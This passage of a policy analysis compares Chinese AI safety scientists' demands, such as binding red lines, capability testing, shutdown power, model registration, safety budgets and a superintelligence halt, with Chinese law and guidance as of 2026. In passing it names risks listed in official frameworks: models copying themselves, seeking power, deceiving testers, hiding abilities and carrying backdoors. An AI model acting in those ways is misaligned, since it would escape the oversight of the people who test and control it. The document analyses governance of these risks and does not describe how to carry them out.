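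Competition between government bodies may also have kept the subject on the policy agenda. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that CAC maintains its influence over AI policy through the yearly updates. It also predicted that a new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, would replace CnAISDA as China's main voice on AI safety abroad. TC260's 2026 principle on cooperation names that organisation as a platform to use. If this prediction proves right, the government will have given the new body a role that the scientists helped to create.

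The scientists may still have had some influence. Officials who read an American report about a deceptive model have to decide whether to believe it, and a Turing Award winner who takes it seriously makes it easier to believe. This kind of influence would leave almost no trace in public documents. But concerns about stability and growth explain which rules became law, and incidents explain the latest examples, which leaves fairly little for the scientists' public warnings to explain.

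### What they asked for and what is law

Another way to measure influence is to compare the scientists' demands with what companies must do.

| Demand | Position in China in late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Binding red lines | The same dangers appear in voluntary guidance | Echoed in words |
| Required testing for catastrophic capabilities | Required tests mainly cover content | Echoed in words |
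| Power to shut down dangerous systems | Emergency stops recommended; mandatory standard on agents in draft | Echoed in words |
| Registration of advanced models | Registration and checks for public services since 2023 | Adopted in part, for other reasons |
| A third of AI research budgets for safety | No target | Ignored |
| A halt on superintelligence | Innovation comes first | Ignored |

The red lines have advanced furthest in written policy. By 2026, TC260's frameworks had covered all five dangers on the list the scientists drew up in Beijing. The 2024 version included copying and power seeking, and the 2025 version covered the risk that terrorists might use AI to obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The 2026 version added detail on deceiving testers and on cyberattacks that agents start on their own. Since foreign laboratories worry about the same five dangers,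 the match does not prove that TC260 used the Beijing list.

A model that could copy itself would cross a red line under the Beijing statement, but the frameworks list that ability as a risk for developers to manage and do not forbid it. For catastrophic AI risks, TC260 commits to "actively study" norms, which leaves open what the norms would be and whether they would be mandatory.

Wen, the legal scholar, points out that the framework may gain some force even though it is not compulsory law. Regulators can judge companies against it during supervision, so a company that ignores it takes a risk. This effect should be strongest on subjects that regulators already inspect. An inspector checking a chatbot's political answers could also ask about the other items in the framework, but has no legal duty to ask whether the model can hide its abilities.

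Policy also only partly meets the scientists' demand for testing. Officials want to combine companies' own assessments with outside checks and spot checks by regulators, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China's national radio. That structure is close to the audits the scientists proposed, but the tests may not cover the same risks. Wang Zhiwei of CAC's technical centre told the broadcaster that regular professional tests were still missing for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. He did not mention replication or deception. The Straits Times reports that current standards allow a developer to commission an outside safety assessment, but they do not seem to require one.

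The power to stop an AI system has the best chance of becoming law. Under the May 2026 policy, users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions, and China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Outlook India that the standard would be the first of its kind in the world. It could give legal force to part of the scientists' 2023 demand in Oxford that developers be able to shut down a dangerous system and every copy of it.

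Dealing with copies of open models will be much harder. TC260 acknowledges that users can remove the safeguards from these models and that nobody can repair every copy at once. Its 2025 answer was to strengthen the assessment of flaws that spread from them, a response that Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin have since asked developers to delay the release of dangerous open models, but the government has generally supported open release and has adopted no such rule.

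Registration is the only one of the scientists' demands that Chinese law has largely met, and it did so before they made it. Rules from July 2023, three months before the first IDAIS statement, required providers of public generative AI services to register their algorithms and assess their safety. The scientists wanted every advanced model registered, but the rules cover only services offered to the public. A company could train a far more capable model for its own use without registering it, although the scientists fear such a model as much as a public one.

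The government has not acted on the two most demanding proposals, a minimum share of research spending for safety and a prohibition on superintelligence. No Chinese rule sets such a share, not even the tenth that Zhang Ya-Qin proposed within China. TC260 calls innovation and development in AI the "first priority" in the same framework that warns about AI improving itself, and Sheehan and Singer had concluded a year earlier that Beijing gave development more weight than risk in both words and practice. No other government has prohibited superintelligence either, so China's inaction on that demand reflects its difficulty more than Chinese politics.

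The September agreement with Washington partly meets the scientists' wish for cooperation on AI emergencies. The events of that summer probably did more to bring it about than Xue's call for "safe zones", since the Americans had to agree too. Thorbecke doubts that the channel will be very useful. It would be used only after something had gone wrong, and during the 2023 crisis over a Chinese balloon, Beijing declined the Pentagon's call on an existing crisis line. The governments also announced a dialogue, which Washington calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement.

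A general AI law could turn some of the official language into legal duties, but China does not have one. Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was accelerating its research into broader legislation, but did not give a date for a draft.
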